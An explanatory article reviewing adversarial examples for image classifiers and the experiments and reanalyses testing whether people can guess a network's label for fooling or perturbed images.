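# Do people and image classifiers use the same visual features? The evidence from adversarial examples

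## What would agreement between people and a network show?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "cat" or "bagel". The best classifiers are artificial neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs and now do as well as people or better on standard tests. An adversarial example is an image that someone has made or altered so that a neural network mislabels it. Some are ordinary photographs with changes too slight for most viewers to notice. Others look like television static or abstract patterns, but a network labels them "armadillo" or "baseball" with near certainty.

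Several experiments have found that people, when they have to choose a label for an adversarial image, pick the network's wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Perhaps the network has learned visual features that people use too, even though its mistakes on these images look like good evidence that networks and people recognise objects differently. Or perhaps people reach the same answer from something much cruder, or from something else entirely. It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing how a network arrives at a label, how researchers make the images, and what exactly they ask people to do.

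### From pixels to a label

The network receives a digital photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel, which give the intensity of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the training photographs the right labels. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 1,000 categories, so the last layer of a network trained on it produces 1,000 scores, one per label.

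The softmax formula then turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a network has three labels and gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" 1 and "vase" 0. The probabilities are then 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A network's confidence in a label is the probability it assigns to that label.

These probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, and the list has no entry for "none of these", so a picture of nothing in particular still gets a label. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same 67, 24 and 9 per cent. High confidence means that one label scored well above the others, and the picture may still be a poor example of the category.

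The closed list accounts for part of the false confidence but not most of it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98 per cent of the samples, with an average confidence of 93 per cent. When they replaced softmax with ten independent outputs, which could all stay near zero, the share of samples given such a probability fell to 68 per cent. They attributed the remaining false confidence to extrapolation, in which the scores keep growing as an input moves away from the training data.

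A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argue that a classifier cannot make this distinction between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing, because it can only return the best match from its list of labels. On their view, "bagel" may be a sensible label for a golden blob if it is the label on the list that the blob most resembles.

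Most of the networks in this literature have one of two designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs. The network stacks many layers of these filters, so later layers cover larger areas of the image. A self-attention network cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them at each layer, however far apart they are.

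### Perturbed images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples for deep networks. They took a photograph that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. They found one for every image they tried. In one set of assorted photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every picture "ostrich" after alterations that were hard to see. In the best-known case, published a year later, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that another network, GoogLeNet, labelled it "gibbon". The perturbation was too faint for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

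Experiments with people mostly need something more controlled, a targeted attack with a fixed limit. The attacker chooses a target class $t$, which is the wrong category to push the network towards, and a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Given a photograph $X$, the task is to find an altered image $X'$ that

$$\text{maximises } P(t \mid X') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |X'_i - X_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

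Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, solve this in small steps:

1. Run the current image through the network and work out, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the probability of the target class.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises that probability.
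3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original.
4. Repeat.

Suppose a photograph shows a vase, the target class is "cat" and $\epsilon = 2$. A pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere between 118 and 122. If raising it helps, steps of one level take it to 121 and then to 122, where it stays. Nobody would notice that change, but the image has 150,528 such values. The following example uses invented numbers and treats the network as a simple weighted sum. The score for "vase" starts 4 above the score for "cat", which between those two labels gives "cat" a probability just under 2 per cent. Moving any one value by one level in the right direction narrows the gap by 0.00003, so moving every value two levels in the right direction shifts the gap by 150,528 × 2 × 0.00003, or about 9. "Cat" now leads by 5, and its probability is above 99 per cent. Random changes of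 the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the gap by something like 0.02.

Goodfellow and colleagues think that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to explain most of the effect. Experiments do show the contrast with noise. When Szegedy and colleagues corrupted handwritten digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. Their much fainter adversarial changes reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero.

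The arithmetic also shows that a perturbation towards "cat" need not contain anything like a cat, because it only has to line up with the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the most damaging perturbation for a very simple classifier that told 3s from 7s, and a person looking at it would not readily connect it with either digit. But Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point to attacks whose results do look meaningful. One, designed to keep working when the picture is rotated or resized, changed the label of a cat picture to "computer" and produced parts that look like a computer's.

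Training networks on attacked images, known as adversarial training, partly protects them from being misled by small perturbations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong adversarially trained networks. These networks correctly labelled between 71 and 80 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and between 42 and 62 per cent under attack at $\epsilon = 4$. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes this continuing vulnerability to a severe mismatch between machine and human perception. If that is right, agreement between people and networks on attacked images needs some explaining.

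One reason to still expect agreement is transfer, where an attack made on one network also misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered against one small network misled a second, similar network 20 per cent of the time, whereas random noise more than four times as strong misled it 5 per cent of the time. Attacks even carried over to networks trained on entirely separate images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a much simpler one both mislabelled the same adversarial digit, they gave it the same wrong label 85 per cent of the time. They suggest that classifiers trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that misleads one also misleads another. Such changes might also mislead people, who have learned to tell cats from vases too, but it is disputed whether people's learning has left them with anything like the same weights.

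### Fooling images

Fooling images are made without a starting photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) produced them with an evolutionary algorithm that kept one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. At each step, the algorithm picked one of these images at random, altered it at random, and ran the result through AlexNet. If the network's confidence in any label was higher than for the image stored under that label, the new image replaced the stored one. The procedure did not reward images for looking like anything to people.

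The results depended heavily on how the program stored an image. With direct encoding, each pixel has its own colour numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently, so the images look like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across all labels was only about 22 per cent, although images for 45 labels reached 99 per cent or more. With indirect encoding, the program stores a formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Because the formula combines functions such as sines and bell curves, one mutation changes the whole picture, and the images have symmetry, stripes and repeated motifs. Their median confidence reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations.

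Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the indirect encoding would produce recognisable pictures, because visitors to a website called PicBreeder had already used it to breed pictures that both people and networks could name. Most of the pictures were unrecognisable, but someone who knows the label can often see a reason for it. The "starfish" has orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Their explanation is that a classifier learns what separates one category from the others, so the algorithm had to supply only those distinguishing features and could leave out the rest of the object. When they deleted some of the repeated motifs, confidence usually dropped a little. The extra copies had been adding to the score, which should not happen if the network relied on the object's overall structure.

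Goodfellow and colleagues made fooling images for a small ten-category network without evolution, by starting from noise and nudging every pixel once towards the chosen label. They concluded that the geometry in the evolved images came from the search procedure and that the network did not require it. If so, the indirectly encoded "baseball" is one of a vast number of patterns that would have received the same label, and it comes from a method that favours tidy, legible shapes. A person who finds the baseball in it shows that some images with this label contain a cue people can use, but doesn't show whether the label depends on that cue.

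### Forced choice and chance

When people can give any answer, they call a slightly altered picture of a vase a vase, and they call static static. To test whether the network's label influences them at all, researchers remove the obvious answer and use a forced choice, in which a person must pick one of the answers offered even if none seems right. The options might be, for example, the network's label and one or more foils, which are wrong answers added by the experimenter. The chance level, which is the rate at which blind guessing matches the network's label, is 50 per cent with one foil and about 2 per cent with 47.

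In another version, described by Elsayed and Mozer (2024) in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, participants saw two nearly identical pictures of the same vase, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked, "Which image is more cat-like?" Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. If the perturbations had no effect on them, they would pick each picture half the time.

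Forced choice makes the comparison fair in one respect, because people must pick a label, as the network always does. But their answers then no longer imply that they recognized anything. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives participants a "Cannot tell" button because, without one, a lucky guess and recognition look the same in the data.

Measured agreement also depends on how researchers count it. They can report how many participants matched the network more often than chance, or the average share of trials on which participants matched it (mean agreement), and the results can differ greatly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, give an example with 48 images and 48 labels. Guessing gives one match on average, so a person with two matches counts as above chance, despite having disagreed with the network 46 times.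 A whole group of such people would score 100 per cent on the first measure. Participants who guessed at random would score about 45 per cent, if half of those with exactly one match also count. Mean agreement avoids this problem and is the better guide to how strong the agreement is.

Agreement between two networks can also be well above chance without being strong. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images using GoogLeNet and then showed them to AlexNet, the two networks gave the same top label to 21 per cent of the images. With 1,000 labels, that is about 200 times the rate expected from random guessing. But the networks still disagreed on about four images in five, even though they had trained on the same photographs.

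Even mean agreement doesn't show why people chose the network's label. For example, people could match the network on 60 per cent of trials with one foil in three different ways. They might recognise the target class in a fifth of the images and guess on the rest, which gives 20 per cent from recognition and 40 per cent from guessing. They might recognise nothing in any image but rule out the foil a fifth of the time because its colour is wrong, and guess otherwise. Or they might lean slightly towards the network's label on every trial.

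Disagreement between people and a network is not decisive either. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image that a network classifies as a gibbon, but they point out that the limits of eyes and monitors would be enough to explain this, whatever features people use to recognise animals.

### Three explanations

Suppose a network labels a golden blob "bagel", and most people, asked to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel", also choose "bagel". Zhou and Firestone themselves worried that people might choose by colour alone.

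People and the network may share a category-specific cue, a visual property that separates one category from similar ones. For example, both may respond to something about the blob that marks it as a bagel and not a pretzel. Anyone who wants to use networks as models of human vision would hope to find such shared cues.

Or they could share only a coarse cue, a property common to many categories, such as colour, curvature or straight edges. The blob is round and golden, bagels are round and golden, and pinwheels usually are not. The overlap would be real but thin, and it would be thinner for the network than it looks. A network that gives "bagel" 99 per cent has given it that against every other label on its list, "pretzel" included, so the image must contain something beyond roundness and gold that raises the network's score for "bagel" above its score for "pretzel". People would be sharing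 the part of the evidence that does the least to single out a bagel. (Nguyen and colleagues suggest this kind of competition as one possible reason why their algorithm struggled with dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has a great many varieties. A pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel tends to raise the score for another, and softmax divides the probability between them.)

The remaining possibility is that people and the network use different cues that happen to favour the same answer. The network's score might rise because of a fine surface texture that no participant notices, while the participants judge by colour. More generally, Reznik and colleagues argue that transfer from networks to people can come from a partial correspondence between the two, so it does not show that they draw the line between categories in the same place.

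The most direct test is to swap the pinwheel for a pretzel. If people and the network share a category-specific cue, agreement may drop somewhat because the choice is harder, but it should stay well above chance. If they share only a coarse cue, such as "round and golden", agreement should fall most of the way to chance, because the cue fits both answers. If they use different cues, agreement might hold, vanish or go below chance, depending on whether people's cue favours the bagel or the pretzel. There would also be no particular reason for agreement to follow the network's confidence from one image to the next.

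The foil must be a class that people can tell from the target class in ordinary photographs. Few people can name breeds of spaniel, so if they score at chance when choosing between two breeds for a fooling image, their score is not evidence about the image. Suitable pairs include cat and dog, or bagel and pretzel.

Low agreement after the swap to a similar foil is evidence against a shared category-specific cue, but it cannot show whether people and the network share a coarse cue or use different cues. People who judge by colour will fall to chance on "bagel" against "pretzel" whether the network's score also depends on colour or depends entirely on texture. Telling these cases apart requires changing the colour without changing the texture, then checking whether people's answers, the network's, or both change.

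## Can people guess a network's label for a meaningless image?

Zhou and Firestone ran the bagel trial once with an unrelated foil such as "pinwheel" and once with "pretzel". Both versions were part of a series of eight experiments, which used five sets of adversarial images from other researchers' attacks. The 1,800 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment had 200 new participants, except the last, which had 400. Zhou and Firestone excluded anyone who did not finish or whose median response took less than a second, which left 1,595 people. The results held when they included everyone.

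### The task

In all but one of the experiments, participants read about "a machine that can look at a picture and tell us what it is". They also read that the machine sometimes gave surprising answers, and that their job was to guess what it had answered for the pictures that caused them. Zhou and Firestone call this a "machine-theory-of-mind" task, after the psychologists' term for working out what someone else thinks.

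The instruction gives people something sensible to do with a picture of static, but a participant might choose "bagel" because of a belief about how computers work, and then her choice would not be evidence about her own vision. Most people probably don't do this, since *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work finding that people tend to assume an AI's decision process mirrors their own. Zhou and Firestone also checked for this directly in Experiment 3b, which didn't mention a machine and simply asked, "What is this?"

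The table gives the main results. "Above chance" means more matches with the network than blind guessing would produce on average, so if every participant guessed blindly, roughly half of the participants and half of the images would still be above chance.

| Experiment | Images | Answers offered | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned fooling images | the network's label and a random label from the set | 98% | 94% |
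| 2 | the same 48 | the network's first and second labels | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | the same 48 | all 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | the same 48, with "What is this?" | all 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 8 static fooling images | all eight images, for one label at a time | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | the nine other digits | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a small patch | the network's label and a random label from the set | 87% | 100% |
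| 7 | 106 three-dimensional objects | the network's label and a random label from the set | 83% | 78% |

These percentages are shares of people and of images, not the rate at which people agreed with the network. Zhou and Firestone reported mean agreement only for Experiment 1, where it was 74 per cent against a chance level of 50. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated it for the other experiments and judged the overall agreement fairly modest.

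### Bagel against pretzel

The first four experiments used indirectly encoded fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against AlexNet. These images have stripes and repeated motifs. In one trial of Experiment 1, a participant sees the golden blob above two buttons, "bagel" and, say, "pinwheel". If she rules out the pinwheel by colour and clicks "bagel", the trial counts as a match with AlexNet.

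Participants tended to reject the network's label for only three of the 48 images. But a randomly chosen alternative label will often differ from the network's label in some obvious way, so Zhou and Firestone ran Experiment 2.

The buttons now read "bagel" and "pretzel", because "pretzel" was AlexNet's second choice for the blob. If most participants still click "bagel", they have presumably used something more specific than colour. (It might be something quite dull. Perhaps they think of pretzels as browner.)

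For 34 of the 48 images (71 per cent), most participants preferred the network's first label. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 58 to 84 per cent, so guessing is unlikely to explain the result. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can pick up "deeper features" that distinguish the network's first choice from close competitors. The share of images had fallen from 94 per cent in Experiment 1 to 71 per cent in Experiment 2. From this fall, they argued that if people found the second label more plausible than a random one but less plausible than the first, then people and the network overlap even in how they rank the labels.

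The fall in agreement is weak evidence that people and AlexNet share a category-specific cue, because we would also expect it if people relied mostly on coarse cues such as colour and curvature. Labels that AlexNet ranks next to each other tend to have more colour and curvature in common than labels drawn at random, so people who judge by those cues will do worse. Agreement stayed above chance, which is better evidence for a shared category-specific cue. How much better depends on how far above chance it stayed, and a count of images doesn't measure that.

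The choice of foil, the network's second-ranked label, also matters. AlexNet generally gave its first label more than 99 per cent confidence, which left less than 1 per cent for the second. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, the second label need not be the one that people find hardest to reject. "Pretzel" is a good test for the blob, but for other images the two labels may name things that look nothing alike to people, or categories that most people could not tell apart even in photographs.

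### Forty-eight labels at once

A network chooses among more than two labels, so in Experiment 3a participants saw the labels of all 48 images together and picked one for each image. Random choices would match the network's label about 2 per cent of the time. For 63 per cent of the images, the network's label was among the five that participants chose most often, against about 10 per cent if they had chosen at random.

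Guessing between two buttons matters least for this result, which shows that the images carry a good deal of information people can use. But a longer list isn't necessarily harder for people who rely on coarse cues. If "bagel" is the only round golden thing among the 48 labels, the other 47 make the choice no harder than "pinwheel" alone did. If the list has four other round golden things, these people will spread their guesses over five labels, and the network's label will still be in the top five. So the top-five measure shows that people can narrow the list down, but not whether they use category-specific cues to do it.

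In Experiment 3b, a separate group saw the same images and labels but answered a different question: "If you had to pick a label for it, what would you pick?" Agreement with the network was almost the same as before, if anything very slightly higher. Participants' ideas about machines therefore explain little of the agreement, at least on these images. Participants were still asked to pick a label, so the experiment does not show that anyone would have called the blob a bagel unprompted.

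### Television static

Experiment 4 reversed the task and replaced the patterned images with eight directly encoded ones, which look like static. Participants saw all eight images at once, with one label and five ordinary photographs of that category, such as the word "robin" beside five robins. They had to pick the image that best matched the label.

For all eight labels, participants picked the right image more often than the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, and for six of them it was their most frequent choice. Some of this success may come from structure that is easy to miss. Zhou and Firestone mention that a very close look reveals a small "object" in each image, often near the centre. Nguyen and colleagues had also allowed that someone who knew the label might find features of the category in some of their static images, though nobody would recognise them without the label. The photographs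 must have helped too, because someone looking at photographs of five robins can search for a speck of the right orange without knowing anything about birds.

Accuracy rose over the eight trials, with a correlation of 0.79 between a trial's position and the share of correct answers. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with such images might teach people to interpret them. A simpler possibility is that participants worked by elimination. All eight images stayed available on every trial, so a person who had confidently matched one to "robin" could rule it out when "centipede" came up, and would have few candidates left by the last label.

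They also use this experiment to discuss the network's near-certainty. If each participant's choice counted as a vote and the votes went through softmax, as a network's scores do, people could also produce a high-confidence answer. This is true, but it depends on whether softmax is applied to the number of votes or to each image's share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 167 people choose one image and 30 choose another. Between those two, softmax on the raw votes gives the leader more than 99.9 per cent, while softmax on the shares, 0.24 and 0.18, gives it about 51 per cent. The comparison shows that a network's confidence can exaggerate a modest lead, but it does not measure how confident any person was.

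### Digits, patches and objects

People can plainly see what a perturbed image shows, so the question is whether they can also tell which label the network gave it. The digits in Experiment 5 came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which attacked LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten numbers. At each step, the attack looks for two pixels that would raise the target digit's score and lower the other digits' scores, and turns both to full brightness. It changed the label to the target in 97 per cent of attempts, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. In the paper's own test, people still named the original digit 90 per cent of the time when the attack had changed less than about 14 per cent of the pixels. The paper concluded that people could not perceive the perturbation.

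Zhou and Firestone removed the original digit from the choices. A participant who saw a 4 that LeNet classified as a 7 had to choose among the nine other digits, so chance was 11 per cent. People chose the network's answer more often than chance on 73 of the 100 images. The two results are compatible, because an image can look overwhelmingly like a 4 and still look slightly more like a 7 than a 2.

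A result in the original work may help explain how people managed this. When its attack started from a blank image, the pixels it brightened formed a clearly recognisable digit for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. For some digits, the attack therefore brightens roughly the pixels a person would use to draw them. But coarse resemblance helps people less here than in Experiment 1, because the nine answers include every digit that resembles the target, whereas a random foil may not resemble it.

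Experiment 6 used colour photographs. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) had misled the network Inception v3 with a visible square patch that covered about 2 per cent of the image and none of the main object. The network classified a picture of a subway train with such a patch in the corner as a "milk can". Zhou and Firestone used 22 of these pictures, all of which the network had assigned to the target class with more than 75 per cent confidence. They asked people to choose between the target label and a random one, each shown with five photographs. People chose the target label more often than chance for all 22 pictures.

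This may be less surprising than it sounds, because Karmon and colleagues had already noticed that many of their patches contain fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target, and look somewhat like a miniature of it. A participant who finds a tiny milk can in the corner is identifying a picture of a milk can. It is less clear whether the network does the same. Brown and colleagues (2017) had suggested that such patches work because the network responds to them far more strongly than to real objects. To examine this, Karmon and colleagues calculated which pixel changes would most quickly undo the mislabelling. Often at least as many of the changes fell elsewhere in the photograph as on the patch, and for one "iPod" patch and one "tree frog" patch, few of them fell on the patch. This is only indirect evidence about what produced the label, since the pixels that would best reverse a decision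 need not be the ones that caused it. But it is a reason not to assume that when a person and a network both give the label "milk can", they have relied on the same part of the picture.

The last set consisted of computer models of solid objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017) recoloured ten models, including a turtle, an orange and a sofa, so that Inception v3 would give a chosen wrong label from almost any angle. Their method renders the object in many random positions and lighting conditions, and adjusts its surface to raise the average probability of that label. They printed one of the turtles, and the network labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

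Participants in Experiment 7 saw three views of an object and chose between the network's label and a random foil, again with photographs. An orange that the network calls a "power drill" is still a sphere, so people had to rely on the markings on its surface rather than its shape. They preferred the network's label for 78 per cent of the objects. They did not prefer it for the other 20 or more, even though Zhou and Firestone had kept only objects and views that the network mislabelled with more than 95 per cent confidence.

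People agreed with the network on several kinds of image, so the agreement is unlikely to be an accident of how Nguyen and colleagues evolved theirs. But for the static, the patches and the objects, the alternatives to the network's label were unrelated to it. Only the second of the eight experiments was designed to rule out superficial matches.

### Why infer shared features?

Zhou and Firestone concluded that there is "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the image features that people and networks prioritise, or can prioritise, when they match an image to a label. They reasoned that the attacks were designed to get a high score from a network, and none was designed to make the target class visible to people. If the score depended only on cues that mean nothing to people, they would have no reason to prefer the network's label to any other. They do prefer it, so some of what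 raises the score must also make the image look more like the target class to people.

They add that this biased the test against agreement, which seems right for the static images. It is less true of the patterned ones, because their encoding favours shapes people can make out.

The words "or can prioritise" also matter, because a forced choice with labels and examples shows what people can find in an image when they look for it. Zhou and Firestone accept that participants probably did not recognise most of the images, in the sense of quickly and spontaneously matching them to a familiar object. They also accept that people could hardly have named the target classes without some idea of the options. They say their experiments may have measured thinking more than seeing.

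They have three replies to the objection that this makes the results uninteresting:

- Labels and context help people to identify ordinary objects too, especially in poor images, so it is natural that they help here.
- Someone who meets an adversarial example in real life may also know the options. If a speed limit sign looks tampered with, the alternatives are other numbers.
- Networks have no clear division between fast recognition and slow reasoning, so we cannot be sure that they recognise anything in these images either.

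The third reply is the most important for the comparison, but it can support either side, as Zhou and Firestone notice. If people have a distinction that networks lack, that is itself a deep difference between them. Still, there is a good case for making people choose from a list when the network has to. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, a later article, argues more generally for "species-fair" tests, because a difference in behaviour may come from the test conditions rather than from underlying ability.

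### The knowable noise conjecture

Zhou and Firestone expected the agreement to hold for other attacks. They mention a small colourful sticker that makes networks label a banana "toaster", and remark that the sticker looks quite like a toaster. Their general prediction, which they call the "knowable noise" conjecture, is that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class, as long as three conditions hold:

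1. The noise that the attack produces is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye.
2. The adversarial image is robust and transferable, so it goes on working after changes such as rotation and also misleads other systems.
3. The system under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

The first condition excludes the panda that a network labels "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even in a forced choice, though others dispute their appeal to the limits of eyesight. Such perturbations also tend to fail the second condition, since slightly rotating or resizing the image usually restores the original label. Some visible attacks are just as fragile. When Karmon and colleagues fitted a patch to one position in one photograph, it stopped working if they moved it by a single pixel. To make a patch work elsewhere, they had to train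 it on many photographs and positions.

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes the "crocodile conjecture", that no small perturbation will make a person classify an arbitrary picture, such as one of bananas, as something chosen in advance, such as a crocodile. Both this conjecture and the earlier one could be true, although they sound contradictory, because a person can insist that she is looking at bananas and still, if forced to choose, find them slightly more like a crocodile than like a teapot.

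The eight experiments are not a strict test of the knowable noise conjecture, because several of the images do not clearly meet its conditions. AlexNet's first label was wrong for 42.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and LeNet could classify only digits, so neither clearly has human-level accuracy on a wide range of images. Karmon and colleagues describe their patches as specific to the network they used for training. People's success at guessing labels outside the conditions does not count against the conjecture, which applies only when they hold. Evidence against it would be a visible, robust attack that misleads several highly accurate networks with images that people find no more like the target class than like a sensible alternative.

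Zhou and Firestone leave open whether an attack can reliably produce images whose labels people reject. The three patterned images whose labels people rejected in Experiment 1 come closest to what an adversarial example is supposed to be, but nobody knew in advance which images those would be. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the only way to find such images may be to show candidates to people.

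## How much agreement remains when the images and answer choices change?

In Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 3a, 161 participants each picked one of 48 labels for each of 48 images. Zhou and Firestone counted 142 of them, or 88 per cent, as matching AlexNet more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed their public data and found that the average participant matched AlexNet on 4.9 images, or 10.1 per cent. Guessing gives one match on average, or 2.1 per cent.

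The two figures are compatible because two matches in 48 trials are enough to put a person above chance. If every participant had a one-in-ten chance of matching the network on each trial, the original method would have put about 98 per cent of them above chance. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the network on as many as half of the images.

### Counting matches instead of people

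People who guess blindly also do quite well on the original count. The probability that such a person gets exactly $k$ matches is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

In a group of people who were guessing, 36.4 per cent would have no matches, 37.2 per cent exactly one, and 26.4 per cent two or more. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches and half of the people with exactly one, so the group would score 26.4 + 18.6 = 45 per cent.

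In his signed review of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, published by eLife, Firestone pointed out that a baseline of 45 per cent makes 88 per cent more impressive, since readers would have assumed a baseline of 50. He also defended counting people, arguing that if 95 per cent of people on a diet lose some weight, the diet can't be totally ineffective, even if nobody loses much. Nguyen and colleagues had called some fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and a count of people is a reasonable way to test whether that holds for these images in general. But to learn whether people and networks use the same features, we also need to know how much each person agrees with the network.

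The table gives the mean agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated for every experiment. The last column is a conversion that makes tasks with different numbers of answers easier to compare. It is the share of trials on which people would have to know the network's label if they guessed blindly on all the others. (They need not have worked this way.)

| Zhou and Firestone's experiment | Mean agreement | Chance | Share of trials "known" |
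|---|---|---|---|
| 1: patterned images, random foil | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| 2: the same images, AlexNet's second label as foil | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| 3a: the same images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 3b: as 3a, with "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 4: static images, eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 5: altered digits, nine answers | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| 6: photographs with a patch, random foil | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
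| 7: three-dimensional objects, random foil | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

Experiments 1 and 2 used the same images and differed only in the foil. Replacing a random label with AlexNet's second choice cut the converted agreement figure from 48 to 23 per cent, so roughly half of the original agreement depended on an easy foil. The remaining 23 per cent is the best evidence in these data that people pick up something more specific than colour or curvature, unless AlexNet's second choice was often an easy foil too.

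The low figures for 48 labels are harder to interpret because some people may have failed to find the network's label rather than rejected it. Firestone says in his review that participants often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read the whole list, and that he and Zhou had meant the task to be as hard as possible. Dujmović and colleagues reply that they focused on this task because it comes closest to what a network does.

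### Who was reliably above chance?

In a blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, Saunders also counted the participants who scored above chance, but included only those whose entire 95 per cent confidence interval lay above chance. In Experiment 1, this raised the minimum score from 25 matches out of 48 to 32. The share of participants above chance fell from 98 to 81.2 per cent, and the share of images from 94 to 85.4 per cent. In Experiment 2, the share of participants fell from 91 to 31.3 per cent, and the share of images from 71 to 54.2 per cent.

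These falls look worse than they are because the share expected from guessing falls too. Nearly half of people who guessed would be included in the original count, but at most 2.5 per cent would be included in Saunders's. The 31.3 per cent in Experiment 2 is therefore still far more than guessing would produce. Firestone made the same point about a similar analysis in the first draft of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, and they removed the analysis.

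The stricter count also depends on how many trials each person did. Experiment 4 had only eight per person. Saunders's text says he used 95 per cent intervals, but his code uses 99 per cent for that experiment, so a participant needed five matches out of eight to qualify. Someone who matched at the average rate of 29 per cent would do that about 5 per cent of the time. Saunders found that 8.4 per cent of participants qualified and called this "exceptionally troubling", but it is about what we should expect from the average rate, so it is no further evidence against the original result.

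He also noticed that participants answered "8" for many of the altered digits, and concluded that most participants had called everything an 8. A preference for 8 can't be the whole explanation. If each digit is the target about equally often, a person who always says "8" is right only when the target is 8, which is the chance rate. Mean agreement was 16 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance, so participants must have got a little information from the images.

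He mistakenly writes that the images in Experiment 1 came from PicBreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures, and that those visitors may therefore have bred the resemblance into them. Nguyen and colleagues evolved the fooling images separately, using AlexNet's confidence to select which ones survived. People still had a smaller part in the selection, because Zhou and Firestone used the images that Nguyen and colleagues had chosen to print, including some chosen for one figure to show how diverse the images were.

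Saunders is right that some of the images look like their labels. He lists the chain-link fence, the spotlight and the monarch butterfly among the images that people matched most often. Nguyen and colleagues had already named all three, along with the bagel, the strawberry and others, as images that resemble their target class.

### A few clear images and many vague ones

Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement varied widely across the 48 images in Experiment 3b, where participants were asked "What is this?" A few images, such as the chain-link fence, got high agreement because they plainly show the object. Others contain something that fits the label but also fits other labels, such as the repeating rectangles of the "computer keyboard". For 21 of the images, agreement was not reliably above chance.

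Firestone objected that the other 27 images are a majority, and that in the easier Experiment 1 the majority was 41 out of 48. Both counts are correct, but they include many images for which people preferred a different label from AlexNet's. The most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's for 75 per cent of the images in Experiment 3a and 79 per cent in Experiment 3b. On average, AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth among people's choices. It would have ranked about twenty-fourth if people had chosen at random, so they could usually narrow down the list but could seldom identify AlexNet's label.

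Saunders argues that an image which looks like a fence is not a fooling image, and that a person who calls it a fence shows only that the network got something right. That is a good reason to leave the chain-link fence out of a study of how people understand a network's errors, but not out of a study of shared features. When people recognise an image made only to get a high score from AlexNet, that is strong evidence that people and the network share a cue. If researchers drop every such image, agreement on the rest will be low partly because of that selection.

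### Lighter, missile, table lamp, volcano

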